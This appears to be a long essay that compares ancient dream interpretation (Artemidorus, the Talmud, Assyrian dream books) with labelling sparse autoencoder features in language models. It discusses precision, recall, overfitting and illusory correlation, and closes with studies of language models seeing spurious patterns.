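The study found some directions with a consistent meaning. For nearly 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as the activation rose. This is far more pairs than chance would produce. But the top ten sentences were a poor way to find such directions, because a sentence has many properties and the ten may share one that is unrelated to the neuron. The study examined neurons in an early language model, and an SAE is designed to find better directions, but the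 results are still a good reason to repeat the labelling on a second collection of texts.

### Similar texts that leave the feature inactive

Reading more texts that activate the feature cannot show how large cell c is, no matter how many collections they come from. To learn that, someone has to find texts that fit the label and check whether the feature is active on them.

Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson did this in a 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. They chose well-known features from one of the company's models, including features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude rated 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to each concept on a scale from 0 to 10. The features were mostly inactive even on clearly relevant snippets. For example, a passage about Angkor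 Wat did not activate the tourist-attraction feature, and a passage about axon growth did not activate the brain-science feature.

Other features were often active on these snippets. One of them seemed to be more active on text very close to the word "brain", where the original feature was often inactive. If several features split the concept, each feature's label is too broad.

Low recall can mean a badly worded label or an unreliable feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two by leaving the label out. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a feature, including 10 top examples, and have it write 10 similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature,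 apparently because some labels were too general.

Tian and colleagues applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, people compared 62 that had failed to activate their feature with real activating snippets, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real snippets, and rated only one failure as unrelated.

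So some features with convincing examples do not activate on very similar texts, but these were only 6% of the well-scored features. Most features did well, with average sensitivity between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with a million features and between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000. The true averages may be lower, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that needed a long context. This excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs.

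These averages seem inconsistent with features that are mostly inactive on their own subject. The studies used different models and SAEs, but their tests also measured different things. Turner and colleagues started from a broad phrase, such as "transit infrastructure", while Tian and colleagues started from the examples. If the top examples for our contract feature were all clauses about what a tenant shall not do, GPT-4.1-mini would write more such clauses, and the feature might be active on nearly all of them. Its sensitivity would then be high, even though the recall of the label "legal contracts" was still 0.10. Much of the low recall may therefore come from labels that are broader than the examples they are based on, and such labels are easier to fix than unreliable features.

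### Filling in the missing cells

Marcus doubted that a complete record of dreams was possible, but a neural network's activations can be recorded completely. Running 60,000 excerpts through GPT-2 XL gives an activation for every neuron on every token, or about 1.2 trillion numbers, and a computer can save them all or produce them again later. The failures are therefore as easy to retrieve as the successes. The main difference between the two kinds of collected cases is that the dream collector had lost b, c and d for good, while a researcher who has read only the top 20 excerpts can go back for the rest at any time.

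The activations give only the row totals, a + b and c + d. To divide each row, someone has to decide which tokens fit the label. Character codes are enough to decide this for almost every token when the label is Arabic script, but when it is brain science, a person or a language model has to read the text and judge, and two readers may disagree.

Estimating precision still takes little work. In the contract example, reading 200 random active tokens in context would usually give a figure within about six percentage points of the true 30%. Recall takes more work because contracts are rare. A researcher reading at random would have to go through about 67,000 tokens to find 200 contract tokens. It's quicker to search for contracts, or to write new ones and run them through the model, whereas Artemidorus could not produce new dreams on demand.

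The completed table will still describe only the texts that went into it. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large SAE were never active on their 10 million tokens of text, so those features had no top examples to read. When they switched to a collection closer to the SAE's training data, the share of inactive features fell to 1%.

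## Contradictory readings and labels that rule out little

Counting successes and failures in a table requires telling them apart. This is easy when the predicted outcome is money within a month. It is much harder when the interpreter can choose between opposite meanings or explain afterwards why the outcome was different. A feature label can have a milder form of this problem, because a broad enough phrase will fit almost any text.

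### Opposite readings of the same dream

In Cicero's dialogue, Marcus tells of a runner about to set out for the Olympic games who dreamed he was riding in a four-horse chariot. An interpreter told him he would win, because horses are strong and fast. Antipho then told him he would lose, because four had run ahead of him. Another runner dreamed he had turned into an eagle. One interpreter said he would win, because no bird flies faster. Antipho called the runner a simpleton and said he would lose, because an eagle chases other birds and so always comes last.

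Marcus also mentions a married woman who wanted a child and dreamed that her womb was sealed. One interpreter said she could not conceive. Another said she was already pregnant, because nobody seals an empty container.

Cicero doesn't report who won the race or whether the woman had a child. Each pair of readings covers every possible result, so one interpreter was bound to be right, and his reason would seem apt afterwards. Marcus concludes that such stories prove only how shrewd interpreters are. This goes slightly too far, since two doctors can disagree about a pulse and one of them may still be skilled. But a client would need to know which interpreter was right more often, and the stories don't record this.

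The Babylonian Talmud, a large compilation of rabbinic law and stories, has a stronger example. In the text published by Sefaria, an online library of Jewish works, Rabbi Bena'ah recalls that Jerusalem had 24 dream interpreters. He once took the same dream to all of them. Each gave a different reading, and every reading came true. The moral is that "all dreams follow the mouth", meaning the interpreter's words decide what happens. In *All Dreams Follow the Interpretation*, the Talmud scholar Haim Weiss places Bena'ah at the end of the second century and says the number 24 may be formulaic.

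The story of Bar Hedya follows soon afterwards. He was a professional dream interpreter who gave good readings to people who paid him and bad ones to people who didn't. Two leading rabbis, Abaye and Rava, came to him with identical dreams, but only Abaye paid. Brand sets out 13 such pairs of readings side by side in *Pt1 ‘All Dreams Follow the Mouth’*. When both men saw lettuce on the mouth of some barrels, Bar Hedya told Abaye that his business would double, like the broad leaves, and Rava that his would turn bitter, like the stalk. He said a barrel falling into a pit meant that customers would look everywhere for Abaye's goods, and that Rava would throw his away. Given a verse about sowing much seed and harvesting little, he applied the first half to Abaye and the second half to Rava.

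Rava could check one of these readings immediately. The two men had dreamed of a braying donkey foal, and Bar Hedya told Rava that the words for "firstborn donkey" were missing from his phylacteries, small leather boxes that hold biblical passages. Rava replied that he had looked and the words were there. Bar Hedya then said that one letter, a *vav*, was certainly missing. Brand points out that the standard biblical text spells the word without that letter anyway.

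Rava later went back alone, still without paying, and said he had dreamed that the outer door of his house fell. Bar Hedya told him this meant his wife would die. After Rava started paying, he reported a dream in which a wall fell, and Bar Hedya told him this meant property without limit. According to Hadran's *Berakhot 56*, which prints the whole story, Bar Hedya later dropped a book in which Rava found the sentence about dreams following the mouth. Rava realised that the misfortunes had depended on Bar Hedya, and cursed him. Weiss finds the book odd because the interpreter's authority seems to come from it, yet the only sentence quoted from it denies that dream images have meanings of their own.

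If a reading brings about its own fulfilment, all 24 interpreters could be right even when they contradict each other. But a list of meanings would then be useless, because a client could predict his future better from whether he paid the interpreter than from the lettuce in his dream. Elsewhere, Rava is quoted as limiting the doctrine to readings that resemble the dream. This limit gives the image some role again, though lettuce resembles both growth and bitterness.

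### How readings survived the outcome

The Assyrian scribes sometimes relied on puns, but the rabbis could also choose among pronunciations and languages. A dream about a cat promises a nice song (*shira na'a*) where people call the animal *shunra*, but a change for the worse (*shinui ra*) where they call it *shinra*. One man dreamed that his father had left him property in Cappadocia. He had no connection with the place, so Rabbi Yishmael split its name into *kappa*, "beam", and *deka*, "ten". The man looked in the tenth beam of his house and found it full of coins.

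Interpreters could also reverse an image's apparent meaning, as in the Assyrian entry about the god's curse. Bar Kappara, another rabbi, dreamed that he had lost both hands, and was told this meant he would be too rich to need them. An interpreter who can reverse an image, and has no rule for when to do so, can predict good or bad fortune from any dream.

A reader could reconcile conflicting entries by adding a condition. One teaching in the Talmud is that a man who dreams of riding an ox will become great, and another is that he will die. The Talmud's solution is that in the second dream the ox was riding the man. Nobody in the discussion mentions a dreamer whose fate would support this correction, though someone may have garbled the original entry.

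Other rules allowed many years for a dream to come true or set no explicit time limit. Rabbi Levi recommended waiting up to 22 years for a good dream to come true, because Joseph had waited that long in the Bible. If 5% of people receive unexpected money in any given month, as in the town of egg-dreamers, and the months are independent, 46% will receive some within a year and practically everybody will within 22 years. Artemidorus expected literal dreams to come true almost at once. Hall (2022), in *Artemidorus, Dream Exegesis, and the Case of the Interpolating Expert Dreamer*, cites his one exception, a man who dreamed of buying a friend's house and bought it three years later. Artemidorus set no explicit time limit for symbolic dreams.

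A dream did not have to come true completely either. In Sefaria's text, Rabbi Berekhya taught that part of a dream may come true but never the whole. Joseph dreamed that the moon, which stood for his mother, bowed down to him, but she was already dead. According to Sefaria's *Dreams in the Talmud*, Rav Hisda went further and held that the sadness a bad dream causes, or the joy a good one causes, is enough without any other event.

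Finally, a dreamer could try to prevent the outcome. Someone upset by a dream could gather three people and tell them he had seen a good dream. They would answer that it was good and should be good, and recite verses about mourning turning into dancing. He could also pray during the priestly blessing, or fast. One rabbi turned down a calf prepared for him because he was fasting over a dream. A person who had dreamed of a river was supposed to get up early and say the verse about peace like a river before the verse about distress coming like a river came to mind.

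These rituals probably comforted people. They also protected dream books from being proved wrong, though there is no reason to think that anyone invented them for that purpose. People could take misfortune after a bad dream as proof that the dream had been right, and credit the ritual if no misfortune came. The three tablets of rituals in the Assyrian dream book would have had the same effect. To find out whether a ritual averted anything, someone would have had to compare people who performed it with people who had the same dream and did nothing.

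Artemidorus could also decide that a dream had never been a prediction. A painter in Corinth who wanted his master dead often dreamed that the roof of his house fell in and that he was beheaded. For most dreamers this would foretell the master's death, but the master was still alive when Artemidorus wrote. Artemidorus explained that because the painter understood symbols, his mind had presented an ordinary wish in symbolic form. Hall considers this case the key to how Artemidorus interpreted dreams.

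Hall also discusses two men who dreamed about oral sex. Artemidorus first took their dreams as predictions, but changed his mind when he learned that both men did the same thing while awake. This revision is more respectable than the one in the painter's case, because he could have asked about the men's habits at the start. In the painter's case, the only stated sign of a mistake was that the master hadn't died.

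### Who is dreaming

Artemidorus told interpreters to find out a dreamer's identity, occupation, birth, financial status, health and age. An interpreter who left something out and went wrong "must blame himself rather than us". In his entry on beards, which Montserrat quotes in an essay on gender in the Roman world, the meaning depends on the dreamer. A long, thick beard is a good dream for an orator. A widow who dreams that she has a beard will marry again, but a married woman will separate from her husband. The dream means death for a small child, because the beard has come too early, and independence for an adolescent. Thonemann (2020), in *Status and Values*, finds similar distinctions of status throughout Artemidorus's dream book.

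Such conditions could reflect real knowledge. A resting pulse of 120 is normal in a baby and worrying in an adult, so a doctor needs to know the patient's age to interpret it. If dreams draw on a person's associations, their meanings should differ between people and change over time. Artemidorus dropped some old readings of dreams about baths because public baths had been uncommon when his predecessors wrote but were widespread in his own day.

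An interpreter could also use the dreamer's circumstances to fit a reading to the outcome. Artemidorus describes a man who dreamed three times, at long intervals, that he had no nose. The first time he was selling perfume, and he lost his shop. The second time he was caught forging a signature and fled the country, because a missing feature disgraces the face. The third time he was ill, and he died, because a skull has no nose. Artemidorus says that the dream referred to the man's trade, then to his reputation and then to his body. But the man presumably had a reputation and a body at the time of the first dream too, so if he had died that year, the comparison with a skull would have explained his death.

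An interpreter could write down a reading, and the facts about the dreamer it depends on, before anyone knows the outcome. This would help show whether the interpreter uses those facts to make the reading or to explain away its failure. Two interpreters could also receive the same written dream and the same facts separately. If they usually disagree, the facts don't determine the meaning. Hall notes that several diviners could inspect the same sheep's liver, whereas a dream can't be repeated, but dream interpreters could at least have read the same account of it. The facts could also be swapped, so that the interpreter reads the perfume seller's dream as a farmer's. If these readings match the outcomes as often as the originals, knowing the dreamer's trade adds nothing.

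Conditions also increase the evidence needed. If each of Artemidorus's six facts had only two values, there would be 2⁶ = 64 kinds of dreamer. With 1,400 dream elements, that makes 89,600 combinations, but Book 5 records 95 dreams. He wouldn't have needed a case for every combination if a few general rules held, such as that a dream of the earth is bad for the sick. But those rules would need testing, and he often gives a fresh reason for each case.

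### What a fit is worth

The cost of flexible readings is easy to calculate. Suppose a dream has m admissible readings, each of which would come true by chance with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none of them comes true is (1 − p)^m, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 0.1 and m = 10, this probability is 0.65. An interpreter who knows nothing but can pick the reading after the event will appear right about two times in three.

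We can compare him with an interpreter whose list is true, so that a fit is certain. After a fit, we multiply the odds that the list is true by the probability of a fit if it is true, divided by the probability of a fit by luck. This ratio is 1/0.1 = 10 for a single reading fixed beforehand, and 1/0.65, or about 1.5, for ten readings.

| Admissible readings | Chance that at least one fits by luck | A fit multiplies the odds by |
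|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

Someone who starts with odds of 100 to 1 against a dream book would reach even odds after two fits of the first kind. With ten readings to choose from, reaching even odds would take eleven fits in a row.

The formula assumes independent readings. If they overlap, as "illness" and "a fever" do, a lucky fit is less likely, so a fit is somewhat stronger evidence. If they are opposites, one of them always fits, so a fit is no evidence. Suppose the Olympic race has 20 equally good runners. The interpreter who says "you will win" has one chance in 20 of being right by luck, so success would multiply the odds in his favour by 20. Antipho's "you will lose" would be right by luck 19 times in 20, so success would multiply the odds in his favour by only 1.05. If the runner accepts whichever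 reading turns out to be correct, the odds don't change.

Bena'ah's case is different because all 24 readings came true, not just one. If each had a 10% chance of coming true, the chance of all 24 doing so by luck would be one in a trillion trillion. For that chance to be even, each reading would have to be about 97% likely to come true for anybody, like "you will hear some news". So if the story is true, and dreams don't foretell events and interpreters don't cause them, the readings must have ruled out almost nothing.

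### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether it matters that a theory came before the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a prediction is traditionally a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theorist constructed it, and an accommodation is a consequence that had already been verified. Predictivists think evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) lists Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among those who have held this view.

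In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes illustrates the appeal of predictivism with a psychic who has never met you and makes many precise predictions about your future. If they all come true, you would have some reason to take her clairvoyance seriously. You would have much less reason if she had instead read about the events in your diary and then explained how your dreams had foretold them.

John Maynard Keynes, on the other hand, saw no difference in principle. The facts and the theory are the same whichever came first, so when somebody learned the facts shouldn't affect how well they support the theory. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, report considerable disagreement, and it has continued. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, defends a benefit of fitting a theory to facts already known.

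The most useful proposal for dream books is Hitchcock and Sober's suggestion, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Overfitting means matching a theory to the accidents of the available data. For example, a curve drawn with enough bends to pass through every point on a graph will predict the next point badly.

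The man without a nose is a good example of overfitting, because each of the three outcomes was given its own reason. Marcus's example of ships' pilots, who expect a storm when they see cuttlefish leaping, could be different. If a pilot had recorded every leap and every storm for years, and one short rule fitted nearly all of them, the rule would deserve some trust even though he had fitted it to events that had already happened. The arithmetic of flexible readings supports this middle position. A fit becomes weaker evidence as the number of outcomes the interpreter could have explained equally well increases, and making a prediction beforehand is a simple way to reduce that number to one.

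Dellsén notes that early writers usually distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the data came after the hypothesis. Others ask whether the theorist used the data to build the hypothesis. The second definition suits feature labels better. A researcher may record every activation before anyone writes a label, which by the first definition leaves nothing to predict. But if GPT-4 wrote the label after seeing five excerpts out of 60,000, the other 59,995 can still test it. An old dream diary that Artemidorus had never read could have tested his entries in the same way.

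### Labels that exclude little

A researcher who has written down a label cannot easily swap it for its opposite, as Bar Hedya might have done, when a text contradicts it. But the label may have been so broad from the start that few texts contradict it.

The same arithmetic shows how much a label rules out. Suppose we pick a random token on which a feature is active, and the token fits the label. If the label is "English prose" and 90% of all tokens are English prose, the fit multiplies the odds that the feature responds only to English prose, rather than being unrelated to it, by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' data, so one fit with the label "Arabic script" multiplies the corresponding odds by about 770.

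A feature's label implies both that the text fits the label whenever the feature is active and that the feature is active whenever a text fits the label. Broadening the label makes the first claim safer but the second riskier. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a method in which a language model puts a feature's direction into words without reading example texts. One of its selected cases is a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, describes as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The token with the highest activation is consistently "forever", and the new method's label is "forever". Neuronpedia's label is safe as the first kind of claim, but it is riskier than "forever" as the second kind because it also covers "eternal" and "permanent". Testing the feature on those words would show whether Neuronpedia's label is a useful generalisation or too wide.

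A label can also describe the texts accurately and still fail to distinguish the feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Samuel Marks and colleagues had labelled the features by hand for an earlier study. There were only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features.

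McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Picking one feature out of N takes log₂ N bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n more. Averaged over all the features, a label therefore provides

log₂ N − Σ (n/N) log₂ n

bits, where the sum runs over the distinct labels. With eight features, of which four are called "plural nouns", two are called "he" and the other two have labels of their own, the total needed is 3 bits. On average 1.25 bits remain after reading the label, so the labels provide 1.75.

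Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits, of which the labels provide 6.65, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of this remainder.

The problem may be less severe in other samples. The 15 most common labels here are all grammatical, and 13 concern singular and plural forms. Those 13 cover 307 features, or 43% of the total. Marks and colleagues were largely investigating how models make verbs agree with their subjects, so they collected many features that respond to plural nouns. A random sample from an SAE with a million features would include features for proteins, football clubs and legal contracts, and would probably have fewer identical labels.

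However, McCann counts two labels as the same only if their wording is identical. "Plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) count as different, although a reader could hardly use them to tell two features apart. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often, but did not measure them. Machine-written labels are often longer than the ones McCann counted, which average three words, so identical wording might be rarer while near-duplicates remained common.

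Some repetition may also be harmless. The 101 features come from 18 different sites in the two models, and McCann acknowledges that a network may need to carry the information that a noun is plural from layer to layer. The ten features labelled "she" are harder to justify because they all come from a single site. Either they respond to different uses of the word that the label doesn't distinguish, or the SAE has split one feature into ten.

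How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Two features can both be correctly labeled as responding to plural nouns. But the label is ambiguous when a researcher writes that a model uses "the plural-noun feature" to choose a verb, since this could refer to any of 101 features. A detection score measures how well a judge given only the label picks out the texts that activate the feature. It wouldn't reveal the ambiguity, because two features with the same label would get the same score if they were active on the same test texts.

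McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score. For each feature, a researcher finds the k other features that are active on the most similar sets of texts, then draws pairs of texts for each of these neighbours. In each pair, one text activates only the original feature and the other, a hard negative, activates only the neighbour. A judge who sees only the original feature's label rates how likely each text is to activate that feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the correct text gets the higher rating, so a label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, the same as guessing. McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test would take about 32 times the resources of a detection score, and has not yet run it.

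It would take less work to divide the detection score by the number of features that share the label, but this would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, which seems too harsh for a true description. It would also be easy to cheat, because adding a different meaningless word to each label would make them all unique. Adding these words wouldn't raise the discrimination score, since a meaningless word doesn't help the judge choose between two texts.

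Researchers could also use the discrimination score to test the finer distinctions that the annotators noticed. The annotators noted that some of the "plural nouns" features are active in algebra or in scientific writing, and they added "not sure if spurious" to one note. These qualifications resemble Artemidorus's conditions about the dreamer, but a researcher can check these against recorded activations. The judge could rate the same pairs of texts twice, first with the label "plural nouns" and then with "plural nouns in algebra". If the score doesn't rise, the extra words haven't helped to identify the feature.

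## Experiments on people: why matched pairs convince

A list of signs can also persuade people who have the full record and no reason to distort it. In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman found this among clinicians who used a drawing test, then reproduced it in students using invented data.

### Eyes and suspicion

In the Draw-a-Person test, a patient draws a man, a woman and himself, and a clinician looks for signs of his personality in the drawings. Manuals listed the signs with their meanings, much as a dream book does. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) reports that Chapman and Chapman (1967) asked clinical psychologists which signs went with which traits. Of those who replied, 91% linked atypical eyes with suspiciousness and 82% linked a large or emphasised head with intelligence. Many earlier studies had failed to find these links in patients.

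The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, for example that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The Chapmans had assigned the statements at random, but the students still reported that atypical eyes went with suspiciousness and broad shoulders with manliness, as the clinicians had.

Dream books often agree because their compilers copied one another. These students hadn't copied anybody, but they shared everyday associations with the clinicians, such as linking suspicion with wide-open eyes and cleverness with a big head. So even when people agree without consulting each other, their agreement may show only that an idea comes easily to mind.

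The illusion was just as strong when students had more time with the drawings, according to King and Koehler (2000) in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*. The Chapmans first showed each drawing for 30 seconds. In a second experiment, students went through the drawings once a day for three days, and in a later one they could look for as long as they wished.

Training doesn't seem to help much either. In 1976, Dowling and Graham paired the scale names of a standard personality questionnaire with statements about behaviour, again with no real link between them. Undergraduates reported links for six of the ten statements, while graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported links for nine. Perhaps the graduate students had a clearer idea of what each scale name suggested, as a trained dream interpreter would of each dream symbol.

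### Handwriting and the wrong personality

King and Koehler measured the influence of such associations more exactly. They collected 40 handwritten copies of the same cooking recipe and paired each at random with an invented profile of the writer's personality. Then 78 students who knew nothing about graphology (reading character from handwriting) studied the collection for 15 minutes and judged how 12 features of handwriting, such as large letters, related to seven personality traits. King and Koehler told them to rely only on the cases they had seen.

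On average, the students found all six links that the researchers had taken from graphology handbooks. They judged writers with large letters to be egotistical, fast writers impulsive and writers whose lines sloped upwards optimistic. A separate group of 80 students, who did not know the study was about handwriting, had rated pairs of words, such as "fast" and "impulsive", for closeness in meaning. Those ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the average judgments.

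King and Koehler also prepared a second version of the collection with every personality score reversed, so that a writer at the 90th percentile for modesty moved to the 10th. Students who judged by the evidence should have reported no links, or opposite ones in the two versions. Instead, the average judgments from the two versions correlated at 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Students asked 84 questions about links may guess, assuming that some links must exist. King and Koehler therefore ran a second experiment, with 58 students, in which some links were real and nearly perfect. Half of these agreed with graphology and half contradicted it. When large writing went with egotism, students rated the link 2.03 on a scale up to 4. When it went just as reliably with modesty, they still got the direction right but rated the link only 0.45. When fast writers were almost always cautious,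 students got the direction wrong and judged them to be impulsive.

People can therefore see a real pattern that goes against their associations, but they tend to underrate it. A compiler who relied on his impressions would probably have left out some true entries, if there were any, because the image and the outcome had nothing obvious in common.

King and Koehler suggest several ways this could happen. People who already associate two things know which link to look for. They may then read ambiguous cases as fitting that link, and remember the fitting cases better than the others. They would end up with too many cases in the favourable cell of the two-by-two table without leaving any out on purpose.

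The students expected a link because of the words. If they had had a good reason to expect one, 40 cases shouldn't necessarily have changed their minds. Graphology has done poorly when researchers have tested it. King and Koehler cite a 1992 review of over 200 studies, which estimated a correlation of 0.12 between personality and what graphologists infer from texts of fixed content. That would account for about 1.4% of the differences between people, too little for anyone to notice by reading samples.

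None of these experiments involved dreams, but many dream-book entries are the kind that participants found convincing. Examples include the Assyrian pun on ravens and income and the likeness between bitter lettuce and a failing business. A client who knows the entry has already been told which link to look for.

### Remembering the right word

In 1991, Rosen and colleagues tested a list of symbols and meanings directly. They were interested in Carl Jung's theory that all humans share unconscious patterns, called archetypes, which appear in dreams and myths as symbols. Their list paired each of 40 symbols with one word, such as a snake with health and a butterfly with soul.

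*Symbol/Meaning Paired-Associate Recall* (Sotirova-Kohli, Opwis and colleagues, 2013) describes three experiments by Rosen and colleagues. American students could not guess the symbols' listed meanings, and when given all 40 words in random order, they matched words to symbols no better than chance. In the third experiment, students saw half the symbols with the listed word and half with a wrong one, then had to recall each word from its symbol alone. They remembered the listed pairs better. Rosen and colleagues concluded that people already held the associations unconsciously.

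*Archetypes, symbols and the apprehension of meaning* (Bradshaw and Storm, 2013) reports a repeat of the test in Australia with 30 of the symbols, which also found better recall for the listed pairs. One of the two researchers later wrote in The Conversation that average recall was "an impressive 66%" when people had learned the listed meanings. He took recall as a measure of the associations' strength, and wrote that the higher it was, "the more reliable and accurate the associations must be". He hoped the list might eventually help therapists interpret their clients' dreams.

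The 66% means little without the figure for wrong pairs. In a study by Sotirova-Kohli and colleagues, 402 students in German-speaking Switzerland recalled 67% of the listed pairs and 60% of the wrong ones, an advantage of 1.3 words out of about 19. The effect is real and remained after the researchers removed correct answers for pairs that students said they already knew.

The results for single symbols make it hard to treat recall as a measure of whether the listed meanings are accurate. Students recalled the word "feminine" 88% of the time when they had seen it with its listed symbol, the moon, and 93% of the time when they had seen it with a staircase. Recall was about as high when the staircase appeared with its own word, "ascent". For the symbol for completion, recall was 88% with the wrong word, "masculine", and 10% with the right one, partly because the German word for completion,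 *Vervollständigung*, was hard to remember. For 16 of the 38 symbols analyzed, recall of the listed pair was lower than the average for the two wrong pairs that used the same symbol or the same word.

About a third of the students said they had made up sentences or stories to connect the picture with the word, which is easy to do with a picture of a woman on a staircase. Sotirova-Kohli and colleagues think personal associations may explain why some wrong pairs did so well, but they still regard the overall advantage as support for archetypes.

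A simpler explanation is that many of the listed words suit their symbols. The Conversation article itself says that people remembered a pair well only if the word was a good description of the symbol. People failed to match the symbols with the words beforehand, but that doesn't rule this out, because seeing that a suggested word fits is easier than picking it from a list of 40.

People remember well-matched pairs better even when there is no true meaning to remember. *Remembering that big things sound big* reports that people remember invented words better when the definitions suit their sound. In *Symbolic forms and cognition*, the more people agreed that a word suited a circle or a square, the better they remembered the pair in a test, though neither shape has a hidden meaning they could have been recalling.

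The recall studies offer some evidence that a snake suggests health, at least to Swiss medical students, 29 of whom said they already knew the pair. Because the experimenters didn't record any dreams or anything about a dreamer's health, the studies provide no evidence about what a snake means in a dream.

### Would a false feature label convince anyone?

There seems to be no published study in which people rated false labels for a language model's features alongside true ones. The closest is a study of BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators sometimes saw patterns in randomly chosen sentences. But the annotators were looking for patterns themselves, with no label to accept or reject.

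Feature labels are in one way safer than the signs in the drawing test, because anyone can see whether an excerpt is from a contract, while nobody can see suspiciousness in a drawing. If a researcher shuffled the labels and put "legal contracts" beside 20 cake recipes, raters would notice. A label that fits the examples but is still wrong is more dangerous. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that responds to the word "Hates" in film titles, which another labelling method had called "third-person singular verbs". "Hates" is such a verb, so a rater who saw only the top examples could reasonably have approved the label. But texts written to fit the label did not activate the feature.

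*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that earlier crowdsourced studies of neuron descriptions usually showed raters only the inputs with the highest activations and asked how well the description matched. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a neuron that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A rater who sees only the first three pictures will find that "animal" and "pet" both fit perfectly. This procedure measures only precision (which Oikarinen and colleagues, like Huang and colleagues, call recall).

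Oikarinen and colleagues tested deliberately wrong labels on scoring formulas rather than on people. They took the record of which inputs a correct label applied to and randomly deleted half the entries to imitate a label that is too narrow. In a second test, they added entries to imitate one that is too broad. A sound formula should give the altered record a lower score than the original. Only five of the 18 formulas passed both tests, and scoring only on highly activating inputs was among the methods that failed.

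Researchers have also given people wrong explanations of a model's decisions, with mixed results. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants saw a picture, a model's prediction and a map of the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered. Some maps were faithful, some came from a model trained on misleading data, and some had nothing to do with the picture. None of the three kinds significantly changed people's accuracy or their trust in the model. But in *How do I fool you?* (2019), misleading explanations led many of the 41 experts to trust a model that experts otherwise found untrustworthy. Whether race and gender appeared in the explanation seemed to matter most. *HIVE* (2021) found that people who saw explanations tended to believe a model's predictions even when these were wrong, though they were more confident about the correct ones.

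These people were deciding whether to trust a model, which is a different task from checking a phrase against a set of texts. The experiments give reason to worry about raters, but they don't measure how many false labels raters would accept.

### Language models as readers

Language models now write most feature labels, and other language models often score them. If these models also report links that aren't there, replacing people with them won't remove the problem.

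In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of patients. In every list, patients who took a treatment recovered no more often than those who did not. The models rated the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the right answer was always 0. GPT-4o-Mini's average rating was 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 33. Invented names for the drugs and diseases did not lower the ratings, so the error did not come only from training text about real medicines. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may come from reluctance to give an extreme answer such as 0. They had no human group for comparison, and all three models are now old.

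*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, up to GPT-5.2, with about 100 people per task. One task described two communities of animals, one with 18 good deeds and 8 bad, the other with 9 good and 4 bad. The proportion of good deeds was the same in both, but when asked to choose a teammate, people picked one from the smaller community 46% of the time and the models only 15%.

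This is weaker evidence of an illusion than it seems, because we know more about the first community and a cautious chooser might prefer it every time for that reason alone. In a control, Mai and colleagues made the larger community slightly worse, with 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the four models they tested still mostly chose it. That choice is harder to defend, though the larger community's proportion of good deeds was less than three percentage points lower.

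Their other task is closer to labelling. People and models read about events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge of emails and a decision about a promotion, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4. GPT-5.2 gave 6.2, but only 2.6 when the order of events made a connection unlikely, so it was using the evidence. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their ratings, but their average was still 11% higher than people's. A labelling model that reads a handful of excerpts also has to judge whether they have something in common or just happen to appear together, and its instructions are usually written as if they have something in common.

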